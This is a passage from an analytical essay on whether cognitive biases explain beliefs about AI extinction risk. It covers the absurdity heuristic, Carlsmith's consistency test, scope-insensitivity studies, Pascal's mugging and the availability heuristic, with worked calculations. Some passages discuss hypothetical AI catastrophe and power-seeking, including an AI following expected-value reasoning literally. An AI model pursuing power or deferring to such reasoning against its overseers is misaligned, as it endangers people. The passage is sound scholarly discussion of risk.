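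But one can work out what such a list would have to contain for Yudkowsky to be right. A logarithmic score penalizes forecasters by the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Someone who gave it 100% loses nothing, while someone who gave it 1% loses 4.61. Suppose that "absurd" means 1% probable, and that 10% of the claims people call absurd come true:

| Probability given to every "absurd" claim | Loss when a claim comes true | Loss when it doesn't | Average loss |
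|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A person who assigns a 1% probability to claims he calls absurd, when 10% of them come true, still scores better than someone who always says 50%. He would score worse only if more than about 15% of the claims came true. A commenter who took Yudkowsky's side used the same 1% and 10% to argue that calling something absurd is "asking to be smacked hard". The commenter is right that the person is penalized for overconfidence, since his expected log loss is 0.47 and would be 0.33 if he said 10%, but this supports saying 10% rather than 50%.

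The more certain people are that "absurd" claims are false, the fewer of those claims have to come true before the heuristic does worse than giving every claim a 50% chance. If "absurd" means a one-in-a-million chance, about 5% is enough. If it means zero, a single mistake brings an infinite penalty. Yudkowsky wrote that people had "ruled out the actual outcomes". Taken literally, this is right only about people who treat "absurd" as "impossible".

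Nobody could consistently give every absurd claim a 50% probability, because some of these claims exclude each other. In 1900, it would have sounded absurd to predict that Peru, Siam or Switzerland would be the first country to land people on the moon, but the three couldn't each have had a 50% chance of being first.

The doubting commenter later distinguished two meanings of "absurd", which can describe a claim that sounds implausible on the surface or one whose probability is tiny. The commenter thought that surface implausibility was some evidence against a claim, but agreed with Yudkowsky that it could never by itself justify a tiny probability for a distant prediction. This seems right, so the strangeness of AI risk might help skeptics justify an estimate of 5%, but not one in a million.

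### When to stop at "absurd"

The blogger Scott Alexander defended his own use of the word "absurd" in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi development whose plans included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and, in his description, as long as Ireland. A reader objected that many true ideas had sounded absurd at first. Alexander himself believes in several things that other people find absurd, including AI risk.

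Alexander replied that every argument rests on an appeal to absurdity somewhere. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check that by studying Saudi construction prices, but then he would be assuming that they had not secretly developed some marvelous building technology. Someone who questions every assumption never finishes, so everybody has to stop at some point.

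Alexander thinks that when you write for others, you can stop arguing once your readers agree that the remaining assumption is absurd. His readers already thought Neom was a bad idea, so he could stop there. He thinks laughter is a bad answer when people really disagree. As a young man he read a book that claimed scientific proof of extrasensory perception, looked for rebuttals, and found only skeptics jeering. The jeering was no use to someone who had just read what looked like evidence. By this standard, ridicule has been a poor reply to AI risk at least since prominent AI researchers began to take it seriously, whether or not they are right.

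None of this helps you decide when to stop if you are thinking alone. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's conditions don't help much either, because they cover the rare cases in which somebody else hands you the facts "on a silver platter". He offers parts of what he calls a mediocre answer. You can make predictions and keep score, and if things you gave a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are stopping too soon. You can also look again when someone you trust asks you to, and occasionally check a belief you feel sure of.

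You can also ask why you heard of the idea at all. A random guess at a number between one and a million needs no investigation. But the Saudi government wanted to spend $500 billion on Neom, and to dismiss the plan Alexander had to explain why a government would waste so much money. He blamed an overconfident ruler and people too frightened to object. He admits that this is much the same as a bias argument, and he says he hates bias arguments, "which always fail".

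I suspect this is how many bias explanations in the AI dispute arise.

People who find the risk absurd have to explain why some scientists and executives say they believe in it, and they can attribute the belief to a religious impulse or a fondness for science fiction. But they have already decided that the claim is false, so their explanation can't count as further evidence against it.

### A gut that lags behind the argument

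While Alexander's problem was when to stop thinking, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) describes thinking an argument through and then not quite believing the result. When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the case strong, but it still didn't feel real. He could picture a nuclear war, with burned cities and starvation, but not an AI catastrophe. When he asked a colleague one night how to imagine an AI killing everyone, the colleague said "whirling knives."

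For some time Carlsmith took his gut disbelief as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because his gut reactions have repeatedly failed to reflect things he already knew. He had expected language models to improve fast, but was still startled when he used a new one. After researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town in 2023, where the characters held a Valentine's Day party, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have called such an experiment very likely. He also points out that people don't expect at a gut level to die, and that this is little evidence that they won't.

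He derives a consistency test from this. Suppose that in 2023 you are 80% sure that GPT-6, a future OpenAI language model, will be "scary smart", and you put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate should already be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). If you say 10% because the danger doesn't feel real yet, you are ignoring your own expectation that GPT-6 will probably be scary smart.

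More generally, your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you expect to hold later. So you should never think there is more than a 1-in-10 chance that your estimate will rise tenfold, or more than an even chance that it will double. Carlsmith's own estimate in 2021 broke this rule. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival once such AI existed, but he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

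Unlike the charge of normalcy bias, this test doesn't require knowing the true risk. If skeptics kept raising their estimates whenever AI did something they had predicted, that would suggest a sense of unreality had been holding the estimates down. One rise would be weak evidence, since they might have learned something new, and a single surprising year could move many skeptics at once. The test also applies to concerned writers. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%. Carlsmith warns against enforcing the rule on tiny numbers that people make up on demand, such as the probability that the next president will be a potato.

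Carlsmith doesn't think the more frightened later self is always right. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that the danger will seem greater on the plane, but shouldn't raise their estimate of it in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgment call, and a skeptic could reasonably disagree. He also had his gut reaction to an AI with a very human-sounding voice, which can unsettle people without being much evidence about the risk of extinction.

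### Strangeness as evidence

Some skeptics openly distrust the argument for AI risk because of its conclusion. In his twenties, Cegłowski often listened to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was "an incredibly persuadable person", and AI scenarios give him the same feeling. He borrows the term "epistemic learned helplessness" from Alexander, who had noticed that he believed every crackpot history he read, and then believed every rebuttal. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander's conviction was a poor guide to the truth. A reader who is so easily persuaded has good reason to resist a strange conclusion even when he can't find the mistake in the argument.

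Gray grants that strangeness is evidence against a claim, but thinks it matters little once you have heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. Gray thinks an argument is useful because it is more likely to work if its conclusion is true than if it is false.

How much a convincing argument raises the probability of a strange theory depends on how well the listener judges arguments. Suppose that one strange theory in 100 is true, and that a listener finds the case for a true theory convincing 90% of the time. If he is also convinced by 10% of the false ones, he will believe 11 false theories for every true one, so a strange theory that convinces him has about an 8% chance of being true. If he is convinced by only 1% of the false ones, the chance is about 48%. Cegłowski is describing the first listener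 and Gray the second. Even the second should take the low starting point into account, because the same argument for an ordinary theory would have left him almost certain.

Anissimov and Mijic complain that futurists make exciting predictions, such as flying family cars by 1960, that nobody records or checks. People who have heard many of these have learned to discount exciting claims about future technology. Warnings about AI sound like more such claims, which gives people a reason to start with a low estimate of the risk.

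Other skeptics object more to the method than to the conclusion. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests that many machine-learning researchers doubt AI risk because they are conservative about what abstract arguments can establish without data. This differs from the absurdity heuristic, which leads people to object only when the conclusion is outlandish. A researcher who consistently distrusts long, untested arguments, because each step adds a chance of error, would also reject one that led to a dull or reassuring conclusion.

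Gray concedes that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem", but argues that some questions force us to rely more on theory. Anyone can test an idea about sandcastles by building one, but testing a bad airplane design may kill the pilot, and existential risks are the most dangerous to test. Laboratory experiments have since made parts of the argument testable, so skeptics have less excuse for judging those parts by how they sound.

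## Scope insensitivity and Pascal's mugging, two opposite charges about very large stakes

Concerned writers use normalcy bias and the absurdity heuristic to explain why people think a disaster unlikely. They use scope insensitivity to explain why people who accept that AI might kill everyone still treat it as one worry among many. Skeptics accuse concerned writers of the opposite error, called Pascal's mugging, which is letting enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability.

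### Birds, lakes and drinking water

In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (2010, first published in 1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people how much extra tax they would accept to pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The mean offers were $80, $78 and $88, so the amount offered per bird fell from four cents in the first group to less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

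People are similarly insensitive to the number of human lives at stake. Yudkowsky cites a 1995 study by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell on the risk from chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, about 600-fold, the average amount people offered to pay to avoid it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If each offer bought one person a year without the risk, people were valuing a life at about $945,000 when the risk was low and $6,300 when it was high. Yudkowsky also cites evidence that we value lives on something like a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, going from 10 million deaths to 100 million adds no more concern than going from 10 to 100.

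The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and their feelings come mostly from that image, however many birds there are. Other psychologists think people are paying for the warm glow of having helped, or that they have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it whichever environmental problem they are asked about.

Carson, who helped run the water study, doesn't think people are insensitive to scope by nature. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997), he grants that a survey can produce insensitivity but argues that a better survey usually avoids it. He counts more than 30 tests that put different versions of a question to separate groups, and most of them found that people would pay more for a larger benefit. In a famous result, Kahneman had reported that people in Toronto would pay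 "only slightly" more to save the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, but Carson read the values off Kahneman's graph and got a difference of 50%.

Some apparent insensitivity is also sensible. Suppose one group is asked to pay to protect a habitat for two endangered species, and another is asked to pay to protect the same habitat for five. The first group may offer as much as the second because they reason that all five species live there anyway. Respondents in the bird study may also doubt that the government would put up the nets. Who funded the research matters too, because governments use such surveys to put a price on damage to nature. Exxon held the copyright on the bird study, and Carson notes that the company sponsored a volume of research against the method. That is a reason to check the bird result against studies by other people, as Carson's tally does.

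People usually do respond to scope, but often far less than in proportion, and that is not always an error. A household that offers $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000 to stay in proportion, and few could spare that much. Carson points out that economic theory by itself predicts only that more of a good thing should not be worth less, not how much more it should be worth. Limited budgets are a weaker excuse when the question is how bad an outcome would be, or how a government should divide its spending.

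### How people judge extinction

None of these studies was about the end of the human species. Yudkowsky suggested in the published version of his chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), that numbers far above the 60 million dead of the Second World War trigger a "different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child, he wrote, hear about an existential risk and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He had no experiment to cite for this, but psychologists have since run some.

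The philosopher Derek Parfit had compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between the first two. He himself saw it between the last two, because only extinction takes away the whole future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with an unnamed catastrophe that kills 80%, which leaves more hope of recovery. They asked only those who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, and varied the question:

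| Version of the question | British who agreed with Parfit | Americans who agreed with Parfit |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further comment | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors would have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

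Among 28 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 86% agreed with Parfit without any prompting.

The majority may simply have counted deaths, which would not make them scope-insensitive. With 8 billion people alive, the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead kills 6.4 billion, and the step from there to extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Anyone who cares only about deaths should say that the first step is worse. Parfit's answer requires counting people who would otherwise be born later, and philosophers disagree about whether and how much to count them. The effect of the reminder is better evidence of neglect, since one short paragraph doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. But half the British and most of the Americans still disagreed after reading it, and participants could guess from such a reminder which answer the experimenter had in mind.

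Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly about priorities. The median American in their first survey put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%. A second American sample ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind homelessness and law and order and ahead of transportation and car crashes. Yet 63% of the first sample had agreed that it should be "the very highest priority" when they weren't asked to compare it with other issues.

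Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. They asked some subjects how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same about the whole world. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't make people more willing to put extinction ahead of health care or schools. In another experiment, subjects spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Most passed the practice trials, but their priorities and thresholds didn't change. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training.

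This looks much like scope insensitivity. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that everyone will die but would rather fix homelessness doesn't seem to be multiplying the probability by the number of deaths. But the surveys didn't include a question about how far a given sum of money would reduce the risk. Nearly all respondents thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly. If they also thought that spending more would achieve little, putting hospitals first was reasonable. They may also have felt that relieving suffering now comes before protecting people who might exist later, a possibility that Coleman and colleagues say they didn't examine rigorously.

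### Caring little and believing little

These subjects did not think extinction improbable, so the surveys are evidence that people can fail to act on a risk without doubting it. Scope insensitivity could explain that inaction, but not why Pinker, or Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone can fail to feel how much worse eight billion deaths would be than a million without misjudging the probability of either. A concerned writer therefore can't answer an argument about probability by citing the bird study.

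A failure to feel large numbers could also distort estimates of probability, in either direction. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2018 in a list of biases that might lead developers to misjudge their own systems. Critch wrote that people without a rigorous way to evaluate both the impact and the likelihood of a disaster are liable to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Someone to whom all small probabilities feel alike may treat one in a billion like one in a thousand, which is the error skeptics see in writers worried about AI risk. Critch thought underestimates were more dangerous, but that doesn't mean they are more common.

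People also fail to act for reasons other than scope insensitivity. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes one in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). Part of him had resisted reading about the subject because he might come to believe that there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years. He wondered whether he could then look his one-year-old grandson in the face if he wasn't making a big effort to reduce the risk. He avoided the subject because he could feel how large the stakes were, though an observer might have attributed his inaction to scope insensitivity.

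### The mugger's offer

Concerned writers often treat the multiplication that Coleman's subjects learned as a rule for choosing. The expected value of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of the probability of each outcome times its value:

expected value = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + p₃ × v₃ + …

The rule is to pick the action with the highest total. Under this rule, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is better than saving one person for certain, since 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

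Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning in the seventeenth century to argue for living as if God exists. He argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs whatever pleasures a believer gives up. One standard reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists, so the infinities cancel out. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) brings the problem back with stakes that are huge but finite. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3^^^^3 people if refused.

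In this notation, 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is bigger again by an amount nobody can picture. You surely think the stranger is lying, but suppose you give the stranger's claim a probability of a decimal point, then as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, then a 1. If you multiply 3^^^^3 by that probability, you still have 3^^^^3 for practical purposes.

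Yudkowsky argues that, under one respectable way of assigning probabilities, the probability of a threat doesn't shrink fast enough to offset its growing stakes. This method halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in its shortest full description. Because 3^^^^3 has a very short description, replacing "a thousand people" with "3^^^^3 people" barely lengthens the hypothesis and so barely lowers its probability, while the stakes grow by a vastly larger factor.

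Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned this into a dialogue in a dark alley, where a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man would come back tomorrow with ten times the wallet's contents, so the mugger offers 2,000 times. Pascal refuses because he thinks the man is much less likely to have 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims magical powers that could deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's expected gain is 1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

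### What is wrong with paying

Researchers measure scope insensitivity in people, and those in the bird study fell short of a standard that seemed reasonable. Pascal's mugging is instead a problem for the expected-value rule, under which people should pay the mugger, while ordinary people do fine by refusing. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that follows the rule literally and lacks the human instinct to dismiss the demand. He wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and that he had no satisfactory solution.

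I know of no experiment showing that people tend to give in to muggings of this kind. The training by Coleman and colleagues comes closest, but its participants learned the rule and kept their old priorities. So skeptics who say that concerned writers have fallen for Pascal's mugging have to show that a particular argument has the mugger's structure, because they can't cite a laboratory effect as they could for the conjunction fallacy.

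All the proposed repairs to the theory have drawbacks. One is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) looks for a principled reason to do so, but acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains. A cutoff also gives odd results when small risks add up. The chance of dying on one short drive is tiny, but someone who ignores it on every drive will never wear a seat belt. Another repair is to put a ceiling on value, so that past a certain point further lives count for almost nothing. This stops the mugger, but it amounts to adopting scope insensitivity on purpose, at least for very large numbers, so anyone who uses it to answer the skeptics' charge of Pascal's mugging becomes open to the charge of scope insensitivity.

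The puzzle doesn't require magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants a pint of beer and argues for it from plausible facts about the long-term future. The stranger says that everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting humanity's future, and that very many people may be yet to live. This argument is much closer to what some people concerned about AI have said.

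### Matthews at the conference

The journalist Dylan Matthews heard such an argument in 2015 at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good. The blog post *my expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints part of his article for *Vox*. When Matthews raised doubts about AI charities, people commonly answered that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk from AI outweighs global poverty, because 10^52 people might exist in the future. Matthews replied that this reasoning could justify just about anything. For example, if a wizard asked for $10 to cast a spell that would save humanity, you would have to pay him.

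The figure of 10^52 is Bostrom's estimate of how many 100-year lives there could be if our descendants travel between the stars and run human minds on computers. In a passage Matthews quotes, Bostrom says that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, it is hugely valuable to cut the risk of extinction by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". He put the value at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10^20. But 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 is 10^30, so on these figures his answer was too low by a factor of ten billion. Even an error that large makes no difference to his argument, which is a fair reason to distrust arguments of this kind and also an example of scope insensitivity.

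Matthews's main objection was that nobody knows the probabilities. Giving $1,000 to Yudkowsky's institute might cut the risk by 10^-17, which would make it an excellent donation, or by about 10^-66, which would make it worthless even with 10^52 lives at stake. Matthews had no faith that anyone could tell which estimate was right.

Scott Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He agreed that the argument from tiny probabilities is philosophically shaky, but said that people working on AI risk neither depend on it nor use it very often. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* likewise accepts that the conference-goers' argument was a Pascal's mugging, and adds that Yudkowsky's institute had disowned it years before. Alexander also denied that 10^-66 was a serious estimate of the chance that a donation would work, because it is lower than the probability he gave to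 a long series of coincidences, about 10^-65. In his scenario, a tornado carries off a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. The ticket in his pocket has just won the lottery, which he also won last week, and the presidential election has ended in a tie.

Alexander is right that people who invent very small probabilities rarely notice how small they are, but he goes a little too far when he says that nothing is ever 10^-66. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is less likely than that. Even with 10^-66 ruled out, a donor who puts the probability at 10^-20 depends just as much on Bostrom's trillions of future people to justify giving. The people Matthews quoted had accepted a "very, very, very small" probability and relied on the 10^52 future lives, so the charge of Pascal's mugging fitted them, whatever the institute's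 official view.

### Two sums

Whether it fits anyone else depends on the probability of the catastrophe and the number of people you count. The table multiplies the two. The middle column uses Bostrom's figure of at least 10^16 future lives, which he considers conservative.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths, counting the 8 billion now alive | Counting 10^16 lives | Counting 10^30 lives |
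|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | 10,000 | 10^18 |
| One in 10,000 | 800,000 | 10^12 | 10^26 |
| One in 100 | 80 million | 10^14 | 10^28 |

A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everyone alive amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death, which is too little to justify reorganizing society. If you also count 10^16 future lives, the expected toll is about 10,000 deaths, comparable to a serious earthquake, and preventing it becomes a reasonable cause. The risk outweighs everything else only if you count something like 10^30 lives, which gives 10^18 expected deaths, over a hundred million times the present population. An argument that needs both a probability that small and a number of lives that large is a Pascal's mugging, or close to one.

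A 1% chance of extinction is different, because it amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, more than the Second World War killed. Someone who gives no weight to future people could still want to reduce it. Gowers reasons this way when he writes that a 0.1% cut in the probability would save over eight million lives in expectation. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes a "bastardized" use of the term "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes. That definition is loose enough to include the usual argument for buying fire insurance.

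The table gives the size of the risk, but Matthews had asked how far an action reduces it, and the action's expected value depends on that reduction. Suppose that a billion dollars of research would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that every dollar helps equally. A donation of $1,000 then lowers it by one in a billion, which would save an expected eight lives among the roughly eight billion people now living. Although that probability sounds as small as those in Pascal's mugging, the donor is buying a small share of a sizable effect, much as a voter does. The donation can therefore be justified without counting 10^52 descendants.

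The supposition is the weak point, because nobody has shown that a billion dollars would achieve that much, and some spending might raise the risk. Benthall (2026) points out in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that many founders of the leading AI laboratories were motivated partly by worry about extinction. Those laboratories now build the systems that concerned writers fear. If you can't tell whether an action makes extinction more or less likely, multiplying by a larger number of lives doesn't help you choose.

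### Is the probability tiny?

Most concerned writers now deny the charge's first premise. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports estimates of about 10–25% from the heads of several AI companies. People who believe such estimates can justify acting without appealing to a trillion descendants, just as a patient can justify surgery for a tumor that has a 10% chance of killing her.

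The same paper lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent skeptic, at below 0.01%. Even 0.01% would mean 800,000 expected deaths, enough to justify funding some research. But LeCun said "below", so the true figure might be much lower.

Skeptics reply that the concerned writers' numbers have no basis. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes the risk seriously, concedes that there is no standard method for calculating such a probability and that every estimate is subjective. Benthall divides risk into the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. He grants that the exposure is huge, since it could include everyone who would have lived until the sun burns out. But he objects that people name the hazard only as "AI", which is too vague to have a probability. If he is right, it is unclear what event the 50% and 0.01% estimates refer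 to.

This is a good objection, but it differs from Pascal's mugging, which requires a tiny probability. An unsupported estimate may be too high or too low. Someone who has no idea whether a bridge will hold should not conclude that the chance of collapse is one in a trillion. To press the original charge against Irving, a skeptic would need evidence about AI to argue that the chance is minute. Skeptics do offer such evidence. But once they have argued that the chance is minute, they have made most of their case, and calling the opposing view a mugging adds only that large stakes don't make up for the low probability.

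Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, shows how easily the two objections can be confused. After debating Bengio in Montreal in April 2026, he wrote in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026) that Bengio's case was a version of the wager. Bengio had said several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing horrible things made it irresponsible not to take measures. That argument does resemble Pascal's, but Doctorow also describes Bengio as "very certain" that such AI is coming, so Bengio isn't relying on a small probability. Doctorow doesn't think current methods will lead to intelligence at all, and the comparison with Pascal obscures this disagreement about probability.

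Doctorow asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He means that people have spent over $1.4 trillion trying to build a superhuman mind and could always say that the next trillion will do it. His question is mainly a problem for investors, since Bengio was asking for safeguards, but a skeptic can ask writers who worry about AI risk something similar. If AI systems grow more capable for twenty years and nothing terrible happens, how far should their estimate of the risk fall? Someone who answers that any remaining chance would still justify the same effort has gone back to the mugger's argument, whatever their original estimate was.

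*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), a paper about possible dangers from physics, suggests two requirements for letting very large stakes influence a decision. The first is to be confident of a lower bound on the probability. The second is to check for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is just as large. The second requirement matters because improbable catastrophes are easy to invent. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of an AI catastrophe deserves all our resources, so does a one-in-a-trillion chance that some unrelated experiment destroys the world, and the list of such possibilities is endless. The list of catastrophes with a 10% chance is short. Concerned writers have not met the first requirement in a way that satisfies skeptics, partly because their estimates often rest on arguments with many uncertain steps.

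A rough check is to make the probability a thousand times smaller and see whether the conclusion changes. Gowers's eight million expected lives would become eight thousand, and he could reasonably return to climate change, his "anxiety of choice" until recently. The same reduction would not have required the people who quoted 10^52 to Matthews to change their minds.

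## Science fiction and the availability heuristic

Concerned writers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more don't need Pascal's reasoning, but a skeptic can still ask why they believe the chance is so high. A common answer is that they and their audience have seen too many films in which machines take over. The psychological version of this charge relies on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

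### Words, deaths and newspapers

Tversky and Kahneman found in 1973 that most people wrongly think a word of three or more letters, picked at random from an English text, is more likely to begin with R, like "rope", than to have R as its third letter, like "park". Yudkowsky, who begins his 2006 list of biases with this experiment, explains that words are much easier to recall by their first letter than by their third, so there seem to be fewer words with R as the third letter.

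People make a similar mistake about causes of death. Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found that people know roughly which causes kill many and which kill few, but greatly overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Their subjects thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which in fact killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. Combs and Slovic (1979) then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. People's errors correlated strongly with the newspapers' selective reporting (0.85 and 0.89).

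These correlations are very high, but they don't prove that newspapers caused the errors. Editors and readers may both dwell on murder because both find it more gripping than diabetes. Part of the pattern would appear even without newspapers, since people who are unsure of a number tend to guess near the middle, overestimating rare causes and underestimating common ones. But that tendency wouldn't explain why people judged homicide more common than diabetes.

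These results are harder to apply to AI. Newspapers report real deaths, so skeptics have to assume that fictional events affect people's estimates in the same way. Lichtenstein and colleagues could also check their subjects' answers against death statistics, but no such statistics exist for human extinction.

### What Pinker and Newport say

Pinker names the availability heuristic, and his 2018 essay applies it to both the public and experts. He argues that the more ways ordinary people can imagine something bad happening, the more likely they think it is. He also blames experts' inflated estimates on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. He adds that commentators have a social incentive to spread fear, because it makes them seem responsible, while those who stay calm seem naive.

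A few lines later, Pinker lists Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster and more than 250 end-of-the-world films to show that Western storytellers are fond of punishing people for technological pride. He doesn't explicitly say that experts got their numbers from such stories, but a reader could easily infer it.

Pinker also makes two arguments about AI that don't depend on whether films have shaped people's fears, so writers concerned about AI risk have to answer them either way. First, he argues that people who fear an AI will seek power confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The two go together in humans because of how we evolved, but a designed intelligence need not want to rule anyone. Second, he doubts that an AI would destroy us by accident while pursuing a goal we gave it. He thinks this would require humans clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to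 put it in charge without testing it, and a machine brilliant at everything except understanding what we meant.

Newport complains of "sci-fi scenarios" without naming availability or any other bias. He calls the idea that AI will program better versions of itself a "trope" that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s and that lets people avoid the technical details. Experiments on how people recall words or deaths neither support nor undermine this complaint.

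### A footnote and a reply

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written books on existential risk, replied to Pinker in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*. Torres asked what evidence Pinker had that availability inflates experts' estimates, and looked up the footnote, which cites six pages of Pinker's earlier book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. According to Torres, those pages mention neither availability nor negativity bias. They are about terrorism, and in them Pinker tells readers "not to dismiss the worst-case scenarios". This leaves Pinker's claim about experts unsupported, though it could still be true.

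Torres also argues that people who study existential risk know about these biases, and that this knowledge helps protect them. A 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, described in Yudkowsky's chapter, gives some reason to doubt this. It tested hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable once you know that it happened. The researchers asked people whether a city had been negligent in taking no precautions against a flood. Of those who knew that the flood had happened, 57% said yes, compared with 56% of those who were also explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias. Availability may be easier to resist, but Torres doesn't show that it is.

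Torres then cites an informal survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. If that is right, extinction isn't the "highly improbable" event Pinker describes. But Pinker says estimates of this kind are inflated, so citing one can't show that he is wrong.

Torres makes a better point in objecting that Pinker mentions only biases that would make estimates too high. Overconfidence could make them too low, as could "apocalyptic blindness", the philosopher Günther Anders's term for a faith in progress so strong that people can't face the possibility that history will end badly. But Torres gives no evidence that these biases affect AI experts, and Pinker gives none that the availability heuristic does.

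The two also disagree about the millennium bug. Pinker uses it to show that technologists can get carried away. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and President Clinton warned that this was "not one of the summer movies". Pinker writes that many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no problems either. Torres points out that the newspaper article Pinker relied on called much of the alarm overblown but also found "legitimate concerns". Even on Pinker's account, the scare began with a real flaw, since old programs stored years as two digits. Engineers could have overestimated the effects of that flaw without being influenced by films.

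### Experiments on fiction and opinion

In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts named science fiction as the strongest influence on what the public thinks about AI, and they mentioned *The Terminator* most often. In his book on autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre asked whether anyone would fear such machines if science fiction had not "primed us with visions of killer robots" (quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS, 2018).

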